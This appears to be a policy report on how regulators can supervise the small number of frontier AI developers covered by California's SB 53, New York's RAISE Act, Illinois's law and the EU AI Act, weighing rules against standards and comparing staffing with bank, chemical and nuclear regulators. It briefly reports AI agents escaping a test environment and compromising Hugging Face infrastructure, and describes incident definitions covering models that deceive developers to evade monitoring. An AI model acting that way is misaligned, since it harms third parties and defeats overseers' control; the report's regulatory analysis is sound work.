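# Supervising a dozen frontier AI developers: what a regulator gains from small numbers, and whether the gains last

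## Which developers do frontier AI laws cover, and how few are they?

Frontier AI laws bind the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, they began with California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025. In *California's SB 53*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum calls it the first frontier AI law. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. Illinois followed that July. The European Union's much broader AI Act has a chapter on the same kind of model.

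Frontier AI laws bind very few firms. Safety regimes for chemical plants and similar hazards cover thousands of sites, while a frontier AI regulator could invite every company it oversees to one meeting. Having so few firms ought to let officials assign staff to each one, fit requirements to it, compare practices across the whole industry and enforce the rules cheaply. The extent of these benefits depends on how small the number is, and there is no official figure yet.

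### Computation, weights and safety frameworks

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. Engineers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The American laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion steps. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study such thresholds, estimated that a training run of that size would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024.

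Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before the model exists, and because more computation has usually meant more capability. But it is a rough proxy, because better methods let later models match earlier ones with less computation.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them. If it publishes them, the model is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and change it, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. The state laws cover both kinds of model. They define "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which clearly includes publishing the weights.

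A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks. It typically names the capabilities that would worry the company (real help with building a biological weapon, for instance), the tests that would reveal them, and the safeguards that would follow. The leading developers were writing these plans before any law required them. California's legislature acknowledged this in the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), but complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The state laws therefore let each company decide most of its plan's content but require it to publish the plan and follow it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with mandatory transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

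The laws single out frontier developers because legislators expected the abilities that could cause a catastrophe to appear first in the largest models, and because they wanted to leave small companies alone. California's findings give both reasons. All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

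### What the four laws require

Under SB 53, a *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The first group has light duties. With each new model, the company must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and contact information. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state. These include deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

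Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. They must publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten subjects, from the capability thresholds they use to the security of unreleased weights. They must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

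New York largely copied California's law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes the March amendments as a deliberate alignment with California. But New York gives its regulator more information and broader powers. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services has a broad power to write rules, which California's law does not give its own agency. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs.

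In California, a developer that wants a different timetable for its internal-use summaries only has to specify one and tell the state, whereas under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the office has to agree to it. New York's timetable requirement is minor, but it is already negotiated one company at a time.

Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. The audits and the framework duty start a year after the rest of the law.

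The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. The Act has no revenue test. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes a safety framework more detailed than the American ones.

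| Law | Who is covered | Main additions to the common core | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | None (the model for the other two states) | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same tests; model developed, deployed or operating in the state | 72-hour incident reports, registration, shared costs | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same tests | Annual independent audit, registration, shared costs | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
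| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Duties to evaluate models and reduce risks | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard. Counting the covered developers therefore takes two tests, one American and one European.

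### Counting the firms

In mid-2025, while California was still debating its bill, only two developers were publicly known to have passed 10^26 FLOP: OpenAI and xAI. That count is a minimum, since it includes only companies whose training runs outsiders could confirm. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated that a sensible law would cover five to ten American firms that year. An essay by Bennett finds three to six companies at the frontier, a smaller group because a company can be well inside a law's scope and still trail the leaders.

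New York and Illinois will each publish the names of the large developers that file disclosure statements. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and companies have until 1 January 2027 to use it. Neither the law nor the announcement of the portal names any covered company, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

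Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), a rewrite of a TechCrunch story, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. When the Illinois Senate Democrats announced the signing of their state's law, they gave ChatGPT and Claude, made by the same two companies, as examples of models from covered developers. Neither source is a legal determination, though neither company seems likely to dispute that it is covered.

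So the count has to come from inference, and some names are much safer than others.

- **Practically certain: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.** OpenAI and xAI passed the computation test in public view. xAI might once have looked doubtful on revenue, but it merged with the social network X in 2025 and the law counts affiliates. Anthropic does not publish its training computation. Its models compete directly with OpenAI's, and its revenue is far over the line.
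- **Very likely: Google and Meta.** Revenue is no obstacle for either. Their computing resources and the standing of their recent models make a run above 10^26 hard to doubt, but that is a judgment about undisclosed figures.
- **Possible: Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.** All three train models of their own and clear the revenue test easily. Whether any one of those models has passed 10^26 is not public.
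- **Unclear: the large Chinese developers,** such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The first two have the revenue. Their training computation is mostly a matter of outside estimates.

We can be reasonably confident that five companies count as large frontier developers. There may be eight American ones, and the total would reach about a dozen if several Chinese companies also qualify. A dozen is a reasonable number for planning a regulator, but New York will probably have fewer firms on its register in January.

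The register will list only companies that have concluded that the law covers them and have filed. A developer will be missing from it if it calculates its total training compute differently or chooses not to file. A developer also becomes covered as soon as it starts training, and outsiders seldom know when that is.

The list of companies that signed the EU's code of practice is a poor substitute for a list of frontier developers, because it includes too many firms and omits an important one, Meta. When the Commission published the list in August 2025, it had about two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some were small companies with no model anywhere near 10^25 FLOP, since the code also covers the lighter duties on ordinary general-purpose models. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act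 still covers it.

### Why the answer moves with the test

Most of the uncertainty above concerns facts that companies don't disclose. The rest comes from the legal tests for which developers are covered. A legislature can change the number of regulated firms by amending one line of those tests.

Lowering the computation threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations brings in companies like Mistral, the leading French developer, and more of the Chinese ones. Coverage also depends on which operations a law counts. The American laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training after the original run) in the total. The California and New York definitions of a frontier developer refer to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use." This suggests that a start-up that downloads someone else's enormous open-weight model and trains it a little more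 counts only its own computation and is not covered. The rule on later training, read alone, might seem to cover that start-up, and if this broader reading prevailed, the number of covered firms could become very large. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but its list does not mention companies that retrain them.

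The revenue threshold limits the number of covered developers more than it might appear to. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. New York's original bill used training costs instead of revenue, and covered a company that had spent more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million on all its models combined.

A revenue test also leaves a gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet for sale could train a model as powerful as any on the market without needing a safety framework. It would have to file only a limited transparency report and incident reports, and the main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. In practice, then, the number of high-revenue developers matters most to an American regulator.

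None of the three state laws uses a model's capabilities to decide which developers it covers, although capabilities are the main concern. According to GovBuddy's copy of the findings, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The Commission's power to designate a model is the closest any of the four laws comes to a capability test. If legislators adopted such a test, the number of covered developers would depend on what their models can currently do, and second-tier developers with a model strong in biology or hacking might quickly be added.

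New York's act applies regardless of where a developer has its headquarters. It covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, with a few exemptions such as academic research at accredited universities. A Chinese company that sells New Yorkers access to its model is therefore covered. One that only publishes its weights may be covered too, if a company in Manhattan downloads the model and runs it there. But the state may be unable to collect a disclosure statement from a developer with no American office or staff, so the number of firms a state can supervise in practice will probably stay close to the number of American ones.

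### Firms and models

By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, but they came from a much smaller number of companies. Each developer releases several models a year, often in different sizes, and older models stay in use alongside new ones.

The laws apply some duties to each company and others to each model. A large developer needs one safety framework and one New York disclosure statement however many models it has, but it must produce a transparency report for every new frontier model and every substantially modified version. Each company decides what counts as substantial, under criteria it must publish in its framework. A regulator with eight registered firms could have dozens of reports to read in a year, and that number can grow quickly even if no more firms register.

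## Why does the number of regulated firms change which kind of regulation is affordable?

A regulator can tell firms exactly what to do, or it can set a broad goal and judge how well each firm meets it. Exact instructions take a lot of work to write but fairly little to check. A broad goal is quick to write, but skilled people need a long time to apply it and must repeat much of the work for every firm. A government overseeing ten firms can therefore afford to judge each one against a broad goal, which would cost far too much across thousands of sites.

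### The cost of writing and the cost of judging

The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official works out what a standard requires afterwards. A rule typically costs more to create, while a standard tends to cost more for people to interpret when they plan what to do and for officials to apply.

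The better choice therefore depends on how often officials apply the law. Let W be the cost of writing it, A the cost of applying it once (including the firm's own lawyers and engineers), and n the number of times officials apply it before they have to rewrite it. A standard is cheaper than a rule when

W(standard) + n × A(standard) < W(rule) + n × A(rule)

or, rearranged, when

n < [W(rule) − W(standard)] ÷ [A(standard) − A(rule)].

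The top of the fraction is the extra cost of writing a rule, and the bottom is the extra cost of judging one case under a standard. Some invented figures show how much n matters.

| Invented figures | Detailed rules | Broad standard |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the law | $20 million | $2 million |
| Applying it once | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Total for 10 firms, one review each | $20.2 million | $4 million |
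| Total for 2,000 sites, one review each | $60 million | $402 million |

The standard costs a fifth as much as the rules with ten firms, but almost seven times as much with 2,000 sites. The two approaches cost the same at 100 applications, because the rules cost $18 million more to write and each application costs $180,000 more to judge under the standard.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to comply with rules than with standards because they can find out more cheaply what rules require. A small industry weakens that advantage. Officials can tell each of ten firms, before it acts, how they intend to interpret the standard. They could hardly do this for 2,000 sites without writing a rulebook.

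Kaplow stressed that how much detail the law should contain is a separate question from whether to settle its content in advance. A regulator could write ten different rulebooks, one for each developer, and leave nothing to later judgement. Fitting requirements to each firm is therefore different from judging each firm's conduct, although a small industry makes both cheaper.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, and the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a model that anyone with a free account can use. Its objective might be to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such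 an event even if it tried, because it lacks specified dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The developer has to write a new case once better tools or further training have improved the model by more than a set margin.

Somebody at the regulator has to read all this and decide whether it is convincing. Buhl and colleagues accept that such reviews take a lot of work but think safety cases may be cheaper to set up than specific rules, which is the same trade-off Kaplow describes.

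They listed six conditions that favour safety cases over rules, one of which is that the law covers few developers. They reasoned that the higher cost of compliance then falls on only a few companies, enforcement costs the regulator less, and reviews are likely to be quicker and more thorough. They thought frontier AI was likely to meet this condition, since only a handful of companies had the computing power, energy, capital and specialists to build it, but they said it was unclear whether that would last.

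The first two reasons concern total costs, since the cost of a safety case to each developer is the same whether the industry has ten firms or a thousand. The third reason is delay, which seems the most important for AI. An official with ten cases may finish a review before the model's planned release, while an official with several hundred will either delay releases across the industry or review the cases superficially.

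The other five conditions would make sense in an industry of any size:

- experts cannot say which precise actions would make a system safe;
- rules are hard to change once they exist;
- developers know far more than regulators;
- the activity is very risky (Buhl and colleagues rate this only "possible" for frontier AI, because experts disagree);
- the companies can absorb the cost.

Regulators can require safety cases in larger industries too. Buhl and colleagues cite regulators that must approve a safety case before licensing a nuclear plant, a railway operator or a petrochemical installation, and there are far more than a dozen petrochemical installations.

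### Starting broad and adding rules

The choice can also change over time. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) use "principle" for roughly what Kaplow calls a standard. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, and a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol is a rule. They advise governments to start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build expertise. They recommend then turning more of the requirements into rules.

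Their advice depends on seven assumptions, and they say that anyone who rejects these may prefer more rules from the start. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that safety practices are young, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires.

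The recommendation includes close oversight of every firm, which is only practical if there are few of them, so the number of developers matters even though it is not one of the seven assumptions. The shakiest assumption is that officials can assess developers' practices, because an official who cannot describe a good test of whether a model helps with bioweapons may also fail to notice when a developer's test is inadequate.

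Still, the sequence fits Kaplow's analysis, because every review teaches officials something about good practice and so makes a sensible rule easier to write. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to find the best practices at the frontier, then turn these into precise rules for later systems of similar capability. A regulator could then reserve case-by-case judgement for systems with new capabilities.

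### Supervision and the dedicated team

A safety case contains only what the developer puts in it, whereas supervision lets officials look for themselves. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as a combination of two powers. Officials can obtain non-public information outside a formal investigation, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at any level. They can also choose how to act on what they learn, from giving informal advice to delaying a launch.

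Wills proposes a law that would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and help spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could demand changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Wills supports supervision mainly because many of the worst risks are still speculative, and supervision lets a government watch for them without fixing rules too early. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could in fact achieve it. The number of firms affects only the last condition, since supervisors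 with too many firms to watch will not achieve much, so it does not by itself determine whether an industry passes the test.

Bennett makes the number of firms an explicit condition for supervision. Bennett wants supervision to be continuous, with a steady flow of information, and dedicated, with staff who stay with one company long enough to learn how it works. Companies can game reporting requirements if they know exactly what officials will ask. Outsiders also struggle to understand complicated companies, and things can go wrong between inspections. For example, developers concentrate their safety testing around new model releases, but a model used in a developer's own research could cause harm before it is released.

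All this is expensive, so Bennett adds two conditions. Accidents must be damaging enough to justify paying for a dedicated team, and there must be few enough firms to keep the total cost manageable. Bennett finds the full arrangement only in banking and nuclear power, and concedes that those regimes may exist partly because of politics as well as for good reasons.

### Why repeated dealings might help

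A dedicated team deals with the same company again and again, which may improve behaviour on both sides. The political scientist John Scholz made this argument in 1984 using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each pursue their own advantage end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A firm can comply in good faith or evade the law, and an agency can be flexible about minor breaches or enforce everything to the letter. Both do better with good faith and flexibility than with evasion and strictness. In a single encounter, though, the firm gains by evading a flexible agency, and the agency gains by being strict with a firm that has been open with it. Each expects the worst of the other, so the firm evades and the agency is strict. If they know they will meet again, each can punish bad behaviour next time, and cooperation may become the better choice for both.

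Some more invented numbers show when it does. Suppose that a cooperative relationship is worth 3 units a year to a developer, undetected evasion is worth 5, and a hostile relationship is worth 1. The agency discovers any evasion after k years and is hostile from then on. The developer values each year at a fraction d of the year before. Cooperation is the better choice when

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

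If d is 0.8, the developer cooperates as long as the agency would catch it within three years (0.8³ is 0.51), but not if detection takes four (0.8⁴ is 0.41). The number of firms affects k, the number of years detection takes. With few firms, officials can look at each one every week, and they should discover evasion sooner than officials who visit once every few years. Small numbers would not help if the regulator were inattentive.

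The calculation also shows a weakness that may be serious for AI. A developer that believes the next two years will decide who wins the race has a low d. If d is 0.6, even a two-year delay in detection makes evasion worthwhile, since 0.6² is only 0.36.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned the idea into a method of enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts with persuasion, escalates to warnings, fines and eventually the loss of a licence if the firm resists, and eases off when the firm cooperates. Wills's supervisors would do much the same, rewarding openness with lighter oversight. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that the conditions encouraging cooperation can also encourage regulatory capture.

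### Ten firms are not ten simple sites

The table of costs is based on one review per firm, which is far too few for a frontier developer. Each developer releases several models a year, and supervisors also have to watch what happens inside the company. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

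Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why this work is so hard to limit. They want the law to regulate the company instead of its individual models, because danger can come from almost anything the company does. It might guard an algorithmic secret badly or fail to vet a new employee. It might also create a serious risk by combining a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that does. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Safety cases also need constant attention. Buhl and colleagues want developers to update them after release, for instance when someone finds a new way around a model's safeguards.

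Suppose each of the ten firms makes ten decisions a year that need a review, and the law needs rewriting every year. The ten firms then produce 100 applications a year, as many as a large industry might. This is exactly the break-even point, so the standard no longer has a cost advantage. Reviews of frontier AI will probably also be harder than inspections of an ordinary site. If each review costs ten times as much under either approach, the rules cost $40 million and the standard costs $202 million.

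A standard may still be affordable, for three reasons. First, a team that already knows a company has less to learn at each release. If every review after a firm's first costs half as much, the standard is again cheaper than rules at the original prices, at $13 million against $22 million, though rules are still much cheaper at the higher prices. Second, supervisors can concentrate on whether the company manages its own risks well and investigate only some decisions in depth, as Bennett recommends. Third, developers can pay for the supervision. Divided among ten firms, $202 million is about $20 million each, or 4 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line in the American laws. For the largest developers, it would be a trivial expense.

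But the most persuasive reply is that the $20 million figure for the rulebook holds only if somebody knows what to put in it. Rules that are cheap to check are poor value if following them does not make anyone safer. This is a strong argument for judgement, but it depends on how little people know about AI risk, so it would be just as strong with a hundred developers.

### Unequal and unpredictable treatment

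Officials who treat every company individually may treat some better than others. Wills lists arbitrary or biased decisions among the drawbacks of supervision, as well as companies' uncertainty about how to comply. Banking supervision is older but has not removed this uncertainty. Tarullo (2026), a former governor of the Federal Reserve, complains that American banking agencies still have not properly explained how supervision should interact with binding rules.

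Requirements tailored to each company also give companies something to bargain over. New York's negotiable reporting timetables are a minor example. A developer knows its own costs better than any official does, and can exaggerate them to get easier terms.

Small groups make private dealing easy. In April 2026, federal regulators invited the chief executives of six large banks to the Treasury to discuss a new AI model, and five came. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the meeting was unannounced and neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve published any account of it. Banks that did not attend had no official way to find out what their competitors had heard.

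A regulator can reduce the unfairness. Buhl and colleagues suggest that it publish guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits. It can also hold every developer to the same objective and vary only the means of meeting it.

Uniform rules offer less protection against favoritism in a tiny industry than in a larger one. When California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in their bill, anyone who followed the industry could make a good guess at which companies would benefit. Buhl and colleagues add that lobbyists may influence the writing of a rule more easily than the review of a safety case. The unpredictability of discretionary regulation is harder to fix, because officials are given discretion so that they can respond to new facts.

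### Few, dangerous or poorly understood

The case for close supervision combines three facts about frontier AI: there are few developers, the stakes are high, and people understand the risks poorly. If only ten companies made concert harps, no government would give each of them a team of supervisors, because little is at stake. Thousands of chemical plants are dangerous, but engineers understand them well enough for detailed rules to control much of the danger. If thousands of companies were training frontier models, officials would still struggle to write good detailed rules, so they would have to rely on broad principles and would rarely examine any one company.

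Judgement is preferable to rules mainly because the risks are poorly understood, while the high stakes justify spending heavily on each firm. If a dedicated team costs $5 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm at its firm, it is worth having whether there are ten such firms or 2,000. But the total bill rises from $50 million a year for ten firms to $10 billion for 2,000.

The number of firms also determines how many experts the government has to find, and that is probably the tighter limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect officials' time, attention and technical competence to be scarce even if money is not. Bennett reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff on each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, ten developers would require 150 to 200 people, and two thousand would require at least 30,000, all of whom would have to understand frontier AI well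 enough to argue with the people who build it.

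## How many staff per firm do frontier AI regulators have, compared with other regulators?

Frontier AI regulators have far fewer staff per firm than the Federal Reserve, which had 15 to 20 for each of the largest American banks in 2014. In 2026 the European Union's AI safety unit had a little over 40 people for perhaps 15 developers, and New York had announced one full-time appointment to its new office. Europe's two or three specialists per company is still a much higher ratio than in chemical safety, where one inspector can be responsible for more than a hundred sites.

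### A county with its own engineers

Contra Costa County, across the bay from San Francisco, has oil refineries and chemical plants near homes. After a run of accidents in the 1990s, the county passed an Industrial Safety Ordinance, which took effect in 1999. The city of Richmond later adopted nearly the same law for plants within the city. By 2012 the two ordinances covered nine sites. About half a dozen county engineers audited each site at least once every three years, and the companies paid fees to cover the cost.

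California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected the same plants under a separate rule. Its specialist unit for hazardous chemical processes had fewer than ten inspectors for more than 1,500 sites across the state. That is at least 150 sites per state inspector, compared with one or two major sites per county engineer. The gap was somewhat narrower in practice, because the county's engineers also covered smaller sites under another accident-prevention programme.

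On 6 August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, releasing a cloud of flammable vapour that caught fire. About 15,000 local people sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, had carried out three planned inspections of the refinery between 2006 and the fire. Together they took 150 inspector-hours, or less than four weeks' work for one person in more than six years. During the same period, inspectors in a special federal programme spent roughly 1,000 hours on each refinery they visited.

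Chevron's refinery was also one of the nine sites with county engineers, but they did not prevent the fire. The Board partly blamed the law, which did not require the company to show that it had reduced its risks as far as practicable. It urged the county to strengthen its ordinance and the state to hire more inspectors with the right technical background. California then began charging refineries a fee to pay for at least 15 more positions in the specialist unit.

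The Board still thought well of the county's approach. In 2011, after an explosion killed two workers at a pesticide plant in West Virginia, it had recommended that local officials there set up a similar programme.

Contra Costa got its ratio by overseeing only nine sites in an industry that has thousands. Any government could do the same by dividing a large industry among enough local offices, but it would need funding to staff all of them well.

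### Chemical sites and nuclear plants

The EU's Seveso Directive covers about 12,000 sites that handle dangerous chemicals. National inspectors have to visit the more dangerous sites every year and the others every three years, unless their country has set its own schedule based on a systematic assessment of the hazards.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 11,740 facilities in its Risk Management Program when it revised the rules in 2024, and it inspects a few hundred a year. If it inspected 300 and each inspection took one official a month, the work would require 25 people, or one for every 470 facilities, and the average facility would wait 39 years between inspections. Facilities with bad records will wait much less, since inspectors concentrate on them and some states do their own inspections, but most facilities could go decades without a federal inspection.

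Nuclear power is at the other extreme. The United States had 94 operating reactors at 54 sites in 2025, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two resident inspectors at each site. Specialists from its regional offices also visited. Reactor owners pay the Commission an annual fee of more than $5 million per reactor. Fifty-four sites is about five times the likely number of frontier developers, so a regulator can afford dedicated staff for well over a dozen firms if the public is frightened enough of an accident and the industry pays.

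### Europe's AI Office

The European AI Office, which opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, has the strongest formal powers of any frontier AI regulator. The Commission says these include evaluating general-purpose models, requesting information and corrective measures from their developers, and imposing sanctions.

The European Commission's AI Office also promotes AI research and helps national governments apply the AI Act, so its total headcount overstates how many people supervise developers. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, of whom over 40 worked in the AI safety unit. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, she said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

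Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission's two most relevant units have 71 people combined. One deals with risk management for the most advanced models, including risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The other deals with regulation and compliance across the AI Act, most of which does not concern frontier developers. The Commission expects about 40 more positions across both units during 2027.

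The AI Act's threshold is lower than the American one, so 15 is a reasonable guess at the number of companies with a systemic-risk model. That gives Europe about 2.7 safety staff per developer, or 4.7 counting everyone in the compliance unit. Filling all 40 new positions would raise the higher figure to 7.4, still less than half the figure for each big American bank group in 2014.

Filling them may be slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought it to about 160. Virkkunen's later figure of "more than 140" suggests that it hired fewer than planned, unless some existing staff left. At the time of the article, the safety unit had no head and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had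 closed the previous December.

The think tank Pour Demain has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It judged the EU AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the coming enforcement work, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. With 15 developers, 160 people would be nearly 11 per developer, though some of them would have to deal with the makers of smaller general-purpose models. If the number of systemic-risk developers doubled by 2030, the figure would drop to about five.

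The office can also hire contractors. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Contractors can build and run tests, which reduces the work for a small staff, but officials still have to decide what the results mean for a particular company.

### New York and California

New York's regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. On 21 September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal seven weeks later, and enforcement begins in January.

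The office must register developers, collect their reports, write rules and, from January 2028, report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. One full-time official for the five companies that almost certainly qualify is 0.2 staff per firm. DIGIT will presumably have more people by the time the law takes effect, but it is unclear how many.

The Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a second team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act in court under Cristy Phillips, previously a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that hiring was under way.

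The unit will cover many subjects besides frontier developers. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) lists consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, along with laws on chatbots and intimate images. The unit will also lend technical expertise to other investigators in the Attorney General's office. Its lawyers may spend most of their time on chatbots, which generate far more public complaints than safety frameworks do.

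New York has scientific help that these numbers don't count. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a research centre based at Binghamton University that will test frontier systems. It will bring together more than 80 scientists from institutions across the state and use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Chip Dispatch reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding and will help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

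Eighty scientists for five companies would be 16 per company, about the Federal Reserve's ratio. But the centre also has its own research programme, and many of the scientists will presumably keep their university jobs, so they are better described as a pool of experts DIGIT can consult. If the arrangement works, DIGIT could manage with fewer technical staff, though it would still need somebody who could understand the experts' answers and use them in an argument with a developer.

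California divided the work among existing agencies. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, the Attorney General enforces the law, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to definitions such as the compute threshold. An emergency agency is used to receiving urgent reports but has no tradition of stationing staff at companies. StateScoop reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up a system of independent safety audits and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers. Auditors could examine each company much more closely than the state does now, without the state hiring many more employees.

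Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff who test frontier models and study their risks, which gives it more experts per developer than any of these regulators. But it has no regulatory powers. Developers give it access by agreement, and it cannot demand documents or fine a company that refuses.

The table compares these regulators with the older ones. The AI ratios use the estimates of 15 developers for Europe and five to twelve for New York.

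| Regulator | Firms or sites | Relevant staff | Staff per firm or site | Inspections | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Seveso inspectors | About 12,000 sites | Spread across 27 countries | Varies by country | Every one or three years by default | Directive of 2012; European Commission site count |
| US EPA, Risk Management Program | 11,740 sites | Perhaps 25 full-time equivalents (estimate above) | 0.002 | A few hundred sites a year | 2024; EPA site count |
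| Cal/OSHA chemical process unit | Over 1,500 sites | Fewer than 10 | Under 0.01 | Three at Chevron Richmond in over six years | 2012; Chemical Safety Board |
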